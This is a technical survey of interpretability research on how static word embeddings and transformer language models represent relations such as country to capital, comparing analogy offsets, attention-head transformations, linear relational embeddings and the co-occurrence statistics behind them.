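In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) found that hidden-state offsets become much more regular after a transformation built from the model's attention heads. An attention head multiplies the hidden state at one position by a matrix *V* and then a matrix *O*, scales the result by how strongly it attends to that position, and adds it to the residual stream at another position.

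In earlier work on Llama-2-7b, Feucht and others had identified two kinds of copying head. Concept induction heads copy a word's meaning, and token induction heads copy the exact token. To extract the meaning from a state, the researchers took the 80 strongest concept heads, out of 1,024 heads in the model, and added up their matrices:

*L* = Σ *OV*.

The 80 heads are spread over several layers, so the model never computes *Lh* in one step. If they were all in the same layer, *Lh* would be the sum of their outputs when each attends only to a word with state *h*.

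The test for capitals went like this:

1. Put "She travelled to" in front of every country and capital, so that the model reads each one as a place.
2. Save the hidden state at the last token of the word, at a chosen layer, and multiply it by *L*.
3. Subtract the result for Greece from the result for Athens and add the result for China.
4. Check whether the nearest word is Beijing, and repeat this for every combination of two pairs.

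Raw hidden states gave the right answer 47 per cent of the time. The transformed states gave it 80 per cent of the time, which is about as accurate as Llama-2-7b when it names capitals after five worked examples. Adding up the matrices of all the model's heads worked less well than using only the 80 concept heads, so the improvement depends on choosing the right heads.

The search covered only the words in the task, which made it much easier than searching the whole vocabulary. It was harder than the usual word2vec test in one respect, because it could return the words in the question. Under the condition from Fournier and colleagues, an accuracy of 80 per cent suggests that most of the transformed offsets are within about 60 degrees of each other.

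The token heads worked better for changes of spelling. With a matrix built from 80 of them, arithmetic such as coding − code + dance = dancing worked about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for raw states. Plural nouns worked with either set of heads, but verb forms such as "searches" worked only with the token heads. Feucht and colleagues suggest that a verb's ending has more to do with grammatical agreement than with meaning. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, choosing particular heads was no better than using all of them.

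The prefix affected accuracy on some tasks. Accuracy on currencies was much lower without "You will have to pay in", possibly because a word like "real" doesn't look like a currency by itself. Accuracy on the capitals of well-known countries was slightly higher without a prefix.

The matrix *L* has full rank, so it does not strictly confine the states to a smaller space. The researchers tested how much of it the arithmetic requires by keeping its strongest *r* directions and setting the others to zero. Accuracy held up with *r* as low as 256, a sixteenth of the model's 4,096 dimensions. The regular offsets therefore occupy a small part of the space, and the rest of a raw hidden state can obscure them. A low cosine between a relation vector and a raw hidden-state offset would be weak evidence that the two differ, because unrelated content could cause it.

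### Are they "the very same vectors"?

On their paper's project page, Feucht and colleagues suggest that the feedforward vectors Merullo and colleagues found "may be the very same vectors" as Athens − Greece after the concept transformation. They present this as speculation and have not tested it. The two results also come from different models, GPT-2 Medium and Llama-2-7b, whose vectors cannot be compared directly.

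Their reason is that the feedforward vectors act in the middle and late layers, after the concept heads have copied the word, so later feedforward layers could have learned to work in the space those heads write to. Suppose the concept heads copy Poland to the end of a question by adding something close to *Lh*(Poland) to the state there. Adding *Lh*(Athens) − *Lh*(Greece) then gives approximately *Lh*(Warsaw), which is what the heads would have written if the question had mentioned Warsaw. This would also deal with the difference in role, because *L* converts the state of a word the model has read into what the heads write where the model makes its prediction.

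The conjecture predicts that the relation vector in Llama-2-7b lies mostly within the 256 directions needed for the arithmetic. This would be easy to check. A random vector would have about 6 per cent of its squared length in those directions, but feedforward outputs for unrelated questions would be a better comparison, since many of the model's vectors may be concentrated in the same few directions.

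### The functional subspace

Lee and Vijayan looked for a small space of this kind without choosing attention heads in advance. They used the 30 directions of greatest variance, which accounted for 40 to 90 per cent of the variance in the hidden states, although the states have thousands of dimensions.

Along each direction, and separately for each layer, they fitted

*a* = α*q* + β*s* + γ,

where *q*, *s* and *a* are the coordinates of the country, the separator and the capital along that direction, and α, β and γ are constants. The table gives the average of each model's three best fits, where 1 is perfect.

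| Model | Country to capital | Antonyms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.89 | 0.86 |

An analogy offset is the special case in which α is 1, β is 0 and γ is the offset. A good fit doesn't require these values. Antonyms fit almost as well as capitals in all six models, yet Feucht and colleagues point out that no constant offset can represent opposites, because the same vector would have to lead from "possible" to "impossible" and back.

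The separator makes the fit even harder to interpret. The model predicts the answer at this token, so the token's state may already contain the capital. If it does, the equation could fit well because β*s* supplies the capital, without any arithmetic on the country's representation.

Lee and Vijayan also tested whether the directions affect the output. In five layers of four of the models, they doubled the last separator's coordinates along the three best-fitting directions. This changed 72 to 100 per cent of the answers to questions about capitals, while changes of the same size along the three worst-fitting directions affected 0 to 25 per cent. For products and companies in Gemma, however, the best-fitting directions changed only 9 per cent of the answers and the worst-fitting 6 per cent. The results suggest that a few directions matter a lot for naming a capital, but not that the model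 gets from the country to the capital by adding a constant vector along them.

### A test that would settle it

Llama-2-7b would be a good model for a direct test because it has separate input and output embeddings, and researchers have already identified its concept heads and estimated its causal inner product. The transfer test, which barely worked for capitals in GPT-J, would first have to work in Llama-2-7b. Researchers could then compute the relation vector *r* and each kind of average offset from half of the countries, measure the cosine between *r* and each offset, and test the vectors on the other half.

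For the unembedding offset *δ*, two cosines are of interest. The ordinary one is *δ* · *r* / (‖*δ*‖ ‖*r*‖). Under the causal inner product it becomes

*δ* · *r* / (√(*δ*ᵀΣ⁻¹*δ*) √(*r*ᵀΣ*r*)),

where Σ is here the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, and the normalisation gains are already multiplied into those vectors. The numerator is the same in both cases because it measures how far *r* raises capitals over countries.

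The two cosines can distinguish a layer that writes the offset itself from one that writes the vector that changes only the relation. In the king and queen example, the offset, (1, 0), would have an ordinary cosine of 1 and a causal cosine of 0.45. For (1, −2), the vector that changed only the sex, the values would be 0.45 and 1. Offsets between input embeddings or hidden states need a different formula because, like *r*, they are vectors to add to a state. For such an offset *d*, the causal cosine is *d*ᵀΣ*r* / (√(*d*ᵀΣ*d*) √(*r*ᵀΣ*r*)).

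These cosines should be compared with at least two baselines. Comparing *r* with average offsets between random word pairs would show how much agreement to expect by chance. Comparing it with the average capital vector, without subtracting the countries, would show whether *r* moves the state from countries to capitals or only adds "capital city".

We must subtract the average of all token vectors from the average capital vector before using it as a baseline. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.518 between the unembedding vectors and their mean, so the vectors share a large component. Averaging many capitals preserves this component and cancels much of the rest. Without the subtraction, the baseline could therefore have a high cosine with almost any vector that contains the shared component. Offsets don't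 have this problem because subtracting one word vector from another cancels most of that component.

A further test would compare individual pairs. If the feedforward layer adds the same vector for every country, its output for Poland should, on average, match Warsaw − Poland no better than it matches the offsets from Poland to other capitals. A clearly better match for Warsaw would mean that the layer also looks up part of the answer.

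The last step is to swap the vectors. The transfer test would replace the relation vector with the offset, scaled to the same length, at the same layers, and measure how often the right capital ranks first among all tokens. It would do the same with the random offsets and the average capital vector. The reverse swap would add the relation vector to the embedding of "China" and check whether the nearest word is "Beijing".

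The average unembedding offset has an unfair advantage in this test. Ignoring normalisation, it raises the logits of capitals relative to those of countries by more, on average, than any other vector of the same length. It could therefore work well when inserted just before the readout, even if the model never produces a similar vector. Success would be stronger evidence at an earlier layer, or with an offset from the input embeddings or the concept heads' space, because the offset is not guaranteed to favour capitals over countries in those cases.

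The two vectors share a direction if the offset works as well as the relation vector and the cosines between them are far above both baselines. If the offset works but the cosines are no higher than for random pairs, they are different vectors that produce the same answer.

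## Do both work for the same relations?

Relation vectors and analogy offsets both tend to succeed when the argument is already strongly linked to the answer. This predicts success better than whether arguments share answers. Merullo and colleagues report that both methods handle relations in which each argument has its own answer, such as country to capital, and fail when several arguments share an answer, as many countries share an official language. But the published figures fit this poorly. Static offsets fail on many relations where every argument has its own answer, and transformers often handle shared answers with a matrix and a constant.

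### Why shared answers might be a problem

A relation is one-to-one if each argument has one answer and no two arguments share an answer. Country to capital is nearly one-to-one. Person to nationality is many-to-one, since Balzac and Zola are both French. Country to language is many-to-many, because many countries have Spanish as an official language and some have several official languages.

An exact offset *r* cannot send two different words *a* and *b* to the same answer *c*:

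*a* + *r* = *c* and *b* + *r* = *c*,

so *a* = *c* − *r* = *b*.

But offsets between word vectors are never exact, and an analogy program only looks for the nearest word. Take the question "Argentina is to Spanish as Mexico is to what?", with vectors of length 1. Leaving out the denominator they share, the score of "Spanish" minus the score of "Mexico" is

(1 + Spanish · Mexico − Spanish · Argentina) − (1 + Mexico · Spanish − Mexico · Argentina) = Mexico · Argentina − Spanish · Argentina.

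For the question "Argentina is to Spanish as Mexico is to what?", "Spanish" scores higher than "Mexico" whenever the vector for "Argentina" is closer to "Mexico" than to "Spanish", which is plausible for two Latin American countries. The vectors could therefore give the right answer, but the usual test excludes "Spanish" because it is one of the question words. This exclusion must account for some of the low scores for many-to-one relations.

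The proof doesn't rule out adding a relation vector in a transformer either, because the vector only has to move the states for Argentina and Mexico to points where "Spanish" has the highest logit, and these points can be different. If transformers don't add a vector when arguments share answers, the arithmetic is not the reason.

### Forty relations in static embeddings

The Google test covers few relations, and pairs of countries and capitals make up more than half of its semantic questions. To correct this, Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka built BATS, the larger test that Rogers and colleagues used, and described it in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (2016). BATS covers four types of relation, with ten relations in each: inflection (plurals and tenses), derivation (new words such as "provider" from "provide"), encyclopaedic facts, and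 lexical relations such as synonymy. They chose frequent words for the grammatical relations, excluded words that can be more than one part of speech, and accepted several answers where more than one is right. GloVe vectors that scored 80.4 per cent on the Google test scored 28.5 per cent on BATS.

*Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning* (Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka, 2016) gives the averages for word2vec's skip-gram vectors. The last column is for LRCos, which replaces the offset with a classifier for the answer's category.

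| Type of relation | One offset | Average of many offsets | Category classifier and closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 61.0% | 69.8% | 87.2% |
| Encyclopaedic facts | 26.5% | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Derivation | 11.2% | 15.2% | 45.6% |
| Lexical relations | 9.1% | 9.6% | 15.4% |

For derivation, the classifier was right four times as often as a single offset. The vectors evidently contain much of the information needed to get from "provide" to "provider", but not as a constant difference. Lexical relations, such as synonymy, are hard for every method. Drozd and colleagues suggest that synonyms don't form a category that a classifier could learn.

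The averages hide large differences between relations of the same type. Gladkova and colleagues list scores for each relation using a second kind of static vector, made by compressing a table of word co-occurrences. Regular plurals scored 71 per cent and capitals 77 per cent. But "provide" to "provider" scored 2 per cent and "same" to "sameness" 13 per cent, though both relations are essentially one-to-one. Country to language scored 28 per cent, higher than nine of the ten lexical relations and all ten derivational ones.

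Merullo and colleagues cite this study for the claim that static embeddings fail on relations that aren't one-to-one. Gladkova and colleagues don't divide their relations that way, and their figures give the division little support. Rare words may explain some of the failures, such as the "life" to "lifeless" relation, which scored zero. They don't explain the failure of the "provider" relation, whose words are about as frequent as those in the male-to-female relation, which scored 25 per cent.

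### Six more relations in GPT-2 Medium

Merullo and colleagues added six relations to their original three and tested GPT-2 Medium on each after one worked example. They looked for the same crossing they had seen with capitals, where the argument rises first and the answer then overtakes it. The last column below gives the accuracy of Gladkova and colleagues' co-occurrence vectors on the matching BATS relation.

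| Relation | Type | GPT-2 Medium's accuracy | Does the argument rise? | Static offset's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to nationality | Many-to-one | 73.2% | No | 10% |
| Country to language | Many-to-many | 71.2% | No | 28% |
| Animal to kind of animal | Many-to-many | 30.4% | No | 10% |
| Singular to plural | One-to-one | 51.6% | Sometimes | 71% |
| Verb to third person | One-to-one | 22.4% | Yes | 37% |
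| Adjective to its "un-" form | One-to-one | 12.0% | Yes | 13% |

They conclude that the mechanism is specific to one-to-one relations. Their best evidence is the country-to-language task. Its arguments are countries, as in the capitals task, and the model gets most answers right, but the country's name hardly rises.

However, this experiment measures only whether the argument rises, not whether an added vector works. Merullo and colleagues didn't save a vector from a question about Argentina's language and add it to a state that predicts "China" to see whether "Chinese" comes out. The argument could fail to rise for a reason unrelated to vector addition. Earlier layers may already have stored "Spanish" in the state for "Argentina" before attention reads it. Attention can then pass on the answer directly, so "Argentina" never needs to be the top prediction at the end of the prompt. Merullo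 and colleagues similarly suggest that the argument may appear there only when the model couldn't add the answer to the argument's state beforehand.

Another problem is that the model gets only 12 per cent of "un-" adjectives and 22 per cent of third-person verbs right, and the argument rises for both relations. A model that can't apply a relation may just repeat the word it was asked about, which would also push the argument up in the middle layers. If the averages include wrong answers, they may largely describe these failures, and if they don't, they rest on few examples.

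Plurals are the clearest counterexample. They are one-to-one and the model answers about half of them correctly, but Merullo and colleagues call the results "mostly negative" because the model seems to use the mechanism only some of the time. Yet plurals are among the relations that static offsets handle best. For adjectives with "un-", the argument rises clearly in the transformer, but static offsets are only 13 per cent accurate. Across these six relations, the rise of the argument doesn't track the success of static offsets.

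### A matrix as well as a constant

Nobody appears to have run the transfer test on dozens of relations. The broadest comparable survey uses a more flexible operation. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a matrix and a constant can get from a subject to the model's answer. Let *s* be the hidden state at the last token of the subject, say "Poland", in an early or middle layer, and let *o* be the final state from which the model predicts "Warsaw". Their linear relational embedding is

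*o* ≈ β*Ws* + *b*,

where *W* is a matrix, *b* a constant vector and β a single number. Each relation has its own *W* and *b*.

They don't train the matrix. They treat everything the model does between *s* and *o* as one function *F*, and estimate *W* and *b* from eight examples of the relation:

1. Put one example's subject at the end of a prompt, after the other seven examples with their answers.
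2. Compute the Jacobian of *F* at that subject. This is the matrix of derivatives, which gives the change in each entry of *o* for a small change in each entry of *s*.
3. Repeat for all eight examples and average the Jacobians to get *W*.
4. Average *F*(*s*) − *Js* over the examples, where *J* is each one's Jacobian, to get *b*.

This is the tangent-line approximation, extended to many dimensions. Near an example *s*₀, *F*(*s*) ≈ *F*(*s*₀) + *J*(*s* − *s*₀), and collecting the terms without *s* gives the constant. The approximation underestimates how much the output changes. For capitals in GPT-J, moving from one country's state to another's changes the output about 4.2 times as much as *W* predicts. Hernandez and colleagues correct for this with β, which they set to 2.25 for every relation in GPT-J.

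They measure faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the approximation and the full model give the same top token. They count only subjects for which the full model answers correctly, so a low score doesn't reflect missing knowledge. In GPT-J, nearly half of the 47 relations scored above 60 per cent. Comparatives reached 98 per cent, past tenses 95 and capitals 88. Antonyms, which no constant offset can represent, reached 69. Company to chief executive reached only 6.

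The approximation also predicts how to change the model's answer. To change its answer for Miles Davis's instrument from trumpet to guitar, Hernandez and colleagues used an approximate inverse of *W* to calculate the necessary change in *s*, then ran the model with that change. Such edits succeeded 81 per cent of the time on average and 99 per cent of the time for capitals. The model therefore uses the information that *W* extracts from *s*, at least for the relations where the edits work.

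### The offset as a special case

If β is 1 and *W* is the identity matrix, the formula becomes

*o* ≈ *s* + *b*.

This is an analogy offset between hidden states. Hernandez and colleagues tested it, calling it "translation" and setting *b* to the average of *o* − *s* over their examples. It was less faithful than the full formula for every category of relation, and they conclude that both the matrix and the constant are necessary.

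That looks like strong evidence against a constant vector, but translation is a much harder task than the one Merullo and colleagues gave their relation vector. For capitals, *s* comes from layer 3 of GPT-J, at the word "Poland", and *o* comes from the end of the last layer, usually at another position. In between, attention moves information about Poland to the end of the prompt and changes its form. Suppose attention writes *Ls* there, where *L* is a fixed matrix, and a feedforward layer then adds a constant *r*. Ignoring everything else in the state, the result is

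*o* ≈ *Ls* + *r*.

The feedforward layer adds the same vector for every country, but translation would still fail here because *L* isn't the identity. The success of a matrix and a constant is therefore compatible with Merullo and colleagues' mechanism, but doesn't confirm it.

In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) turned the BATS relations into prompts for GPT-J, estimated the matrix *W* and the constant *b* in the same way, and tested each alone.

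For 14 relations between forms of a word, the matrix alone had a faithfulness of 90 per cent, and adding the constant raised it only to 95. For the other relations, the matrix alone reached 40 per cent and the two together 61. Adding a constant to the subject's state without the matrix failed on word forms but worked fairly well for many relations of meaning and fact. For the relation between things and their colours in Llama-7b, the constant alone scored 45 per cent, the matrix alone 19, and both together 70.

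These results are nearly the opposite of what the comparison with word2vec predicts. Static offsets work best for inflection, but a constant offset between GPT-J's hidden states can't reproduce it. A constant offset does fairly well for colour, which is a many-to-one relation. This may be partly because there are few colours to choose from, so pushing towards common ones is often right.

Xia and Kalita infer that the model encodes word forms by multiplication instead of addition. I think this goes too far, because good results from a matrix alone don't rule out an added vector. Suppose the subjects' states share a component, so that some vector *m* has an inner product of 1 with every state *s*. The matrix *A* + *rm*ᵀ then turns *s* into *As* + *r*, the same result as applying *A* and adding a constant vector *r*.

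The high score for word forms may also be misleading, because faithfulness compares only first tokens. If the tokenizer splits "seriousness" into "serious" and "ness", a matrix that returns only "serious" counts as faithful. When Xia and Kalita checked the top predictions for adjectives and their "-ness" nouns, they found 7 full forms, 35 bare stems and 6 errors. For plurals, all 42 were full forms, so the plural score is much more convincing.

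### Why are some relations easier?

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) repeated the faithfulness test on OLMo-3-7B, an open model from 2025. It used the 28 relations whose subjects are named things, such as people, countries and companies. The table compares some of its results with the earlier ones for GPT-J.

| Relation | Subjects per answer | Faithfulness in GPT-J | Faithfulness in OLMo-3-7B |
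|---|---|---|---|
| Country to language | 1.7 | 88% | 100% |
| Athlete to sport | 63.6 | 76% | 95% |
| Country to largest city | 1.0 | 92% | 92% |
| Musician to instrument | 85.5 | 59% | 89% |
| Country to capital | 1.0 | 88% | 87.5% |
| Landmark to country | 9.2 | 36% | 80% |
| Company to headquarters | 4.1 | 21% | 54% |
| Country to currency | 1.3 | 58% | 40% |
| Person to father | 1.0 | 7% | 7.5% |
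| Company to chief executive | 1.0 | 6% | 5% |

Because the two groups chose layers and values of β differently, small differences between the models mean little. The OLMo figures for languages, capitals and largest cities are each based on fewer than ten countries.

One-to-one relations are among both the easiest and the hardest. Across all 28 relations, faithfulness was slightly higher where more subjects shared an answer (rank correlation 0.36), though this could be due to chance. The proof about exact offsets doesn't apply to a matrix, because a matrix can send two states to the same point by shrinking the difference between them to zero. A matrix also has fewer answers to distinguish when subjects share them.

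Rohweder and colleagues found a much better predictor of faithfulness, which uses no information about the relation. They put each subject into the neutral prompt "{} is known for", took the hidden state halfway through the model, and multiplied it by Jacobians averaged over other subjects of the same type, such as other countries. They then decoded the result into a ranking of all tokens. A relation gets a high score if the model's answers to questions about it, such as "Warsaw" for Poland's capital, come near the top. In the version they report first, which also subtracts the states of the other subjects, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. In Qwen3-8B, decoding the state directly predicted faithfulness better, with a correlation of 0.79.

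They conclude that faithfulness depends mostly on how strongly the subject's hidden state already predicts the answer. A country's hidden state strongly predicts its capital, but a person's seldom predicts their father's name. Analogy arithmetic on static embeddings likewise succeeds far more often when the vectors for the argument and answer are close, so both methods do best when the starting vector is already closely related to the answer. This similarity is weak evidence that they are the same phenomenon, since any method that starts from that vector would benefit from such a relationship.

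A low faithfulness score doesn't prove that a matrix cannot find the answer. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) fitted linear maps with more data per relation and aimed at the answer's unembedding vector instead of the final state. It found a usable linear signal in five models, with an average reciprocal rank of 0.69 for facts about people and 0.58 for facts about companies. Eight examples may be too few for some relations. According to Rohweder and colleagues, *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) found that linearity varies with the phrasing of a relation, the layer and the model.

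The dataset distorts some scores. For 54 of 91 people, OLMo's answer about where they studied begins with "University", so an approximation can be faithful without identifying the institution. Obscure people cause a different kind of error. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top token was a fragment of "whistleblowing", apparently because the model associated the name with a law firm. Rohweder and colleagues also found that two relations about presidents scored 100 per cent only because the model and the approximation both predicted a space before the year. When they moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 74 and 79 per cent.

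### Does the constant carry the relation?

If the model moves every subject's information in the same way and then adds a constant for the relation, different relations should share a matrix and differ only in that constant, *b*. Rohweder and colleagues tested something close to this by exchanging the matrices of two relations. They chose 22 countries, such as Australia, whose capital isn't the largest city and for which OLMo-3-7B can correctly name both cities. They kept the constant for capitals but used the matrix for largest cities.

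The constant for capitals gave the right capital for 12 of the 22 countries, both with its own matrix and with the matrix for largest cities. The constant for largest cities gave 12 right answers with its own matrix and 8 with the matrix for capitals. Neither constant gave any right answers without a matrix or when paired with another country's state.

So the constant largely determines whether the answer is Canberra or Sydney, while the matrix and the state supply Australia. This is the closest result in a recent model to the split between argument and relation in analogy arithmetic. It also improves on the transfer test, where "Beijing" could have come from a vector that favours cities in general, because here the constant has to favour capitals over other large cities. The constant could still represent "capital city" instead of "capital of", with the state determining the country. The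 mother and father relations would be a better test because the answers to both are names of people, but the approximation almost never gets either right.

The matrix isn't completely interchangeable. When Rohweder and colleagues took it from a question about currencies, the constant for capitals gave only 6 right answers, and with the neutral prompt it gave 7. They had also chosen β using an earlier version of the experiment that included some of the same countries. The constant is calculated and covers many layers, so the result doesn't show that any one feedforward layer writes it.

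A constant that favours a category should produce an answer even when the state contains none. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four chat models about invented people, places and companies, using 200 questions for each of 15 relations. The better a matrix and a constant fitted a relation, the more often the models made up an answer instead of replying that they didn't know, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84. For example, when asked which country the invented Tedoso Hall is in, one model answered the United States. This resembles the default answers that analogy arithmetic produces when the offset is too long. Lu and colleagues stress that the evidence is only correlational, and some relations may have answers that are easier to guess.

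### Relations and methods compared

The table shows results for individual relations. The static figures are for Gladkova and colleagues' co-occurrence vectors, with the question words excluded as possible answers. The middle column gives the share of arguments for which adding Merullo and colleagues' vector ranked the right answer first among all tokens. The last column gives faithfulness in GPT-J. Its figures for single relations come from Hernandez and colleagues, and its average over word forms comes from Xia and Kalita. The three measures have different baselines, so the numbers can be compared within a column but not across a row.

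| Relation | Static offset | Vector added in GPT-2 Medium | Matrix and constant in GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and capital | 77% | 21.3% | 88% |
| Verb to past tense | 32% | 7.8% | 95% |
| Colour word to uppercase | Not tested (lower-case vocabulary) | 53.5% | Not tested |
| Singular to plural | 71% | Not tested; argument rises only sometimes | 95% (average for word forms) |
| Adjective to comparative | 61% | Not tested | 98% |
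| "Provide" to "provider" | 2% | Not tested | 95% (average for word forms) |
| Country to language | 28% | Not tested; argument does not rise | 88% |
| Person to nationality | 10% | Not tested; argument does not rise | Not tested |
| Person to father | Not tested | Not tested | 7% |
| Company to chief executive | Not tested | Not tested | 6% |

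## Do both arise from the same statistics of text?

Analogy offsets come from regularities in which words appear near each other, and much the same mathematics applies to a transformer's unembedding vectors. This explains why Warsaw − Poland and Beijing − China should be roughly parallel in both kinds of model, but not why a feedforward layer learns to output a relation vector.

### From word counts to an offset

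People usually train word2vec with a shortcut called negative sampling. For each pair of neighbouring words in the text, the program draws *k* random words and adjusts its vectors to tell the real neighbour from the random ones. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that, given enough dimensions, this training reaches its optimum when every input vector *v*(*w*) and output vector *v′*(*c*) satisfy

*v*(*w*) · *v′*(*c*) = log( p(*w*, *c*) / (p(*w*) p(*c*)) ) − log *k*.

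The fraction compares how often two words appear near each other with how often they would do so by chance. Its logarithm is called the pointwise mutual information, or PMI. The fraction also equals p(*c* | *w*) / p(*c*), so subtracting the equation for "Poland" from the one for "Warsaw" cancels both p(*c*) and *k*:

(*v*(Warsaw) − *v*(Poland)) · *v′*(*c*) = log( p(*c* | Warsaw) / p(*c* | Poland) ).

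The right side is the logarithm of the factor by which the probability of the context word *c* changes when "Warsaw" replaces "Poland". If replacing "China" with "Beijing" changes each context word's probability by the same factor as replacing "Poland" with "Warsaw" does, the two offsets have the same inner product with every output vector. If the output vectors also span the space, the offsets must be equal.

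The table shows this with invented numbers. Each entry is how many times more often than chance a word appears near one of four context words.

| Word | mayor | border | Polish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 0.5 | 4 | 16 | 0.5 |
| Warsaw | 4 | 1 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Factor, Poland to Warsaw | 8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| China | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 16 |
| Beijing | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 8 |
| Factor, China to Beijing | 8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

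Relative to chance, "Poland" appears near "border" twice as often as "China" does, but this doesn't matter because only the factors have to match. In base-2 logarithms, both differences are (3, −2, −1, −1).

Word pairs in real text don't match so neatly. Journalists often write "Beijing" when they mean the Chinese government, and probably use "Warsaw" this way less often. Suppose the word "sanctions" becomes twice as likely when "Beijing" replaces "China", but half as likely when "Warsaw" replaces "Poland". The differences then have a fifth entry, 1 for China and −1 for Poland, and the cosine between them falls from 1 to 0.88. Many such mismatches would leave the offsets only weakly parallel.

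### Why would the factors match?

In *Analogies Explained*, Allen and Hospedales (2019) tried to derive the parallelogram from what an analogy means, using the idea of a paraphrase. Two sets of words paraphrase each other if the distribution of surrounding words is the same for both sets when all the members of each appear together. For king − man + woman ≈ queen, the sets are {king, woman} and {man, queen}. They prove that the PMI values of "queen" equal those of king − man + woman plus error terms. One error term measures how far the two sets are from being paraphrases, and the rest measure statistical dependence between the words within each set.

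The proof concerns PMI values, so applying it to word2vec requires further assumptions. The step from PMI values to word vectors must roughly preserve addition, and the words in each set must sometimes appear together in the text.

Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, checked the theory on 100 million characters of Wikipedia. They found that the step from PMI values to word vectors may be close enough to linear. But only 16 per cent of the word sets needed for the BATS analogies appeared together within a five-word window, although word2vec trained with the same window scored as well as expected. For the sets that did appear, Fournier and Dunbar ranked about 100 million pairs of words by how well they paraphrased one side of the analogy. The pair from the other side was usually millions of places from the top.

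This is strong evidence against paraphrases as the explanation, but it doesn't affect the argument from matching factors. That argument uses only how often one word appears near another, which is all word2vec trains on, whereas a paraphrase depends on which words surround "king" and "woman" when they occur together.

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, give a simpler reason for the factors to match. In their model, a word is a list of attributes, each with two possible values, such as royal or not royal. Each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently, so the co-occurrence ratio for words *i* and *j* is a product with one term per attribute:

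p(*i*, *j*) / (p(*i*) p(*j*)) = *P*₁(*i*, *j*) × *P*₂(*i*, *j*) × … × *P*_d(*i*, *j*),

where each term depends only on the two words' values for that attribute. If "king" and "queen" differ in a single attribute, every other term cancels when we divide one word's ratio by the other's. The remaining factor is the same for "man" and "woman". Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the offsets become exactly parallel in a space with about as many dimensions as there are attributes.

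Attributes with more than two values work the same way, so the model can cover countries and capitals. One attribute would be whether the word is a country or a capital, and another would be which country it belongs to. If real offsets arise this way, they encode only a change of category.

The model also correctly predicts that, on Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, vectors built from the logarithms of the co-occurrence ratios solve more analogies than vectors built from the ratios themselves. Real languages lack words for most combinations of attributes, so the researchers also tested a version of the model with 12 attributes that kept only 15 per cent of the possible words and added noise. Analogies still worked very well.

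In their most informative test, they took every word pair that defines a relation and set its co-occurrence in the Wikipedia data to zero, as if "king" and "queen" had never appeared near each other. Accuracy on the analogies hardly fell. A 2020 study by Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos had already found that analogies still work after such a removal. Offsets therefore come from how each of the two words relates to thousands of others, not from sentences like "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", and removing one entry among thousands makes little difference.

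The model leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes that depend on each other. The use of "Beijing" to mean the Chinese government is an example of both.

### How the offset forms during training

Matching the PMI of every pair exactly could take as many dimensions as there are words, and word2vec has only a few hundred. Training therefore finds an approximation, and the choice of approximation greatly affects accuracy on analogies. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) trained 200-dimensional vectors for 10,000 words on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Word2vec scored 68.0 per cent on the Google analogy test, while vectors from the best least-squares approximation to the PMI table scored 8.4 per cent.

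The least-squares method does badly because PMI goes to minus infinity for words that never appear together, so it spends most of its limited capacity on rare pairs. Karkada and colleagues avoided this by simplifying word2vec's loss function instead. They replaced it with an approximation that is accurate when inner products are small, and weighted the word pairs so that they could solve the training process exactly. If two words appear together *x* times as often as chance, the target for their inner product becomes

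2(*x* − 1) / (*x* + 1).

This is close to log *x* when *x* is near 1, but always lies between −2 and 2. Vectors trained this way scored 65.1 per cent, nearly as high as word2vec. With this target, the two differences in the table of countries and capitals are no longer exactly parallel, but their cosine is still 0.98.

In the exact solution, the vectors acquire one new direction at a time, starting with the strongest pattern in the text. On Wikipedia, the words closest to the first three directions were people's names, words about government and words about geography. The offset for a relation is mostly a combination of a few early directions rather than a direction of its own. For verb tenses, many of these directions had to do with history or change over time.

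Karkada and colleagues describe each offset as a signal shared by the whole relation plus noise specific to the pair. This explains why offsets for the same relation typically have small positive cosines, and why averaging many of them gives a more accurate vector. The directions learned early in training add mostly signal and the later ones mostly noise, so the offsets can become less parallel as training continues. Relations with a higher peak signal-to-noise ratio did better on the analogy test.

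Accuracy doesn't always fall as noise builds up, because adding dimensions also moves words further apart. The point Japan + Paris − France may be further from Tokyo, but Tokyo can still be the nearest word. The theory is limited as a comparison with transformers because it gives each word the same input and output vector, as tied embeddings do.

### From neighbouring words to the next token

In a transformer, the inner product of the offset *u*(Warsaw) − *u*(Poland) with the final state is the log-odds of "Warsaw" over "Poland". This has the same form as the word2vec equation, with whole texts in place of single context words. If the odds of "Warsaw" over "Poland" equalled the odds of "Beijing" over "China" after every text, the two offsets would have the same inner product with every final state, so they could differ only by a vector orthogonal to every final state. *Geometry of Semantics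 in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) similarly extends the matrix account of word2vec to next-token prediction, with concepts emerging as the principal components of the training statistics.

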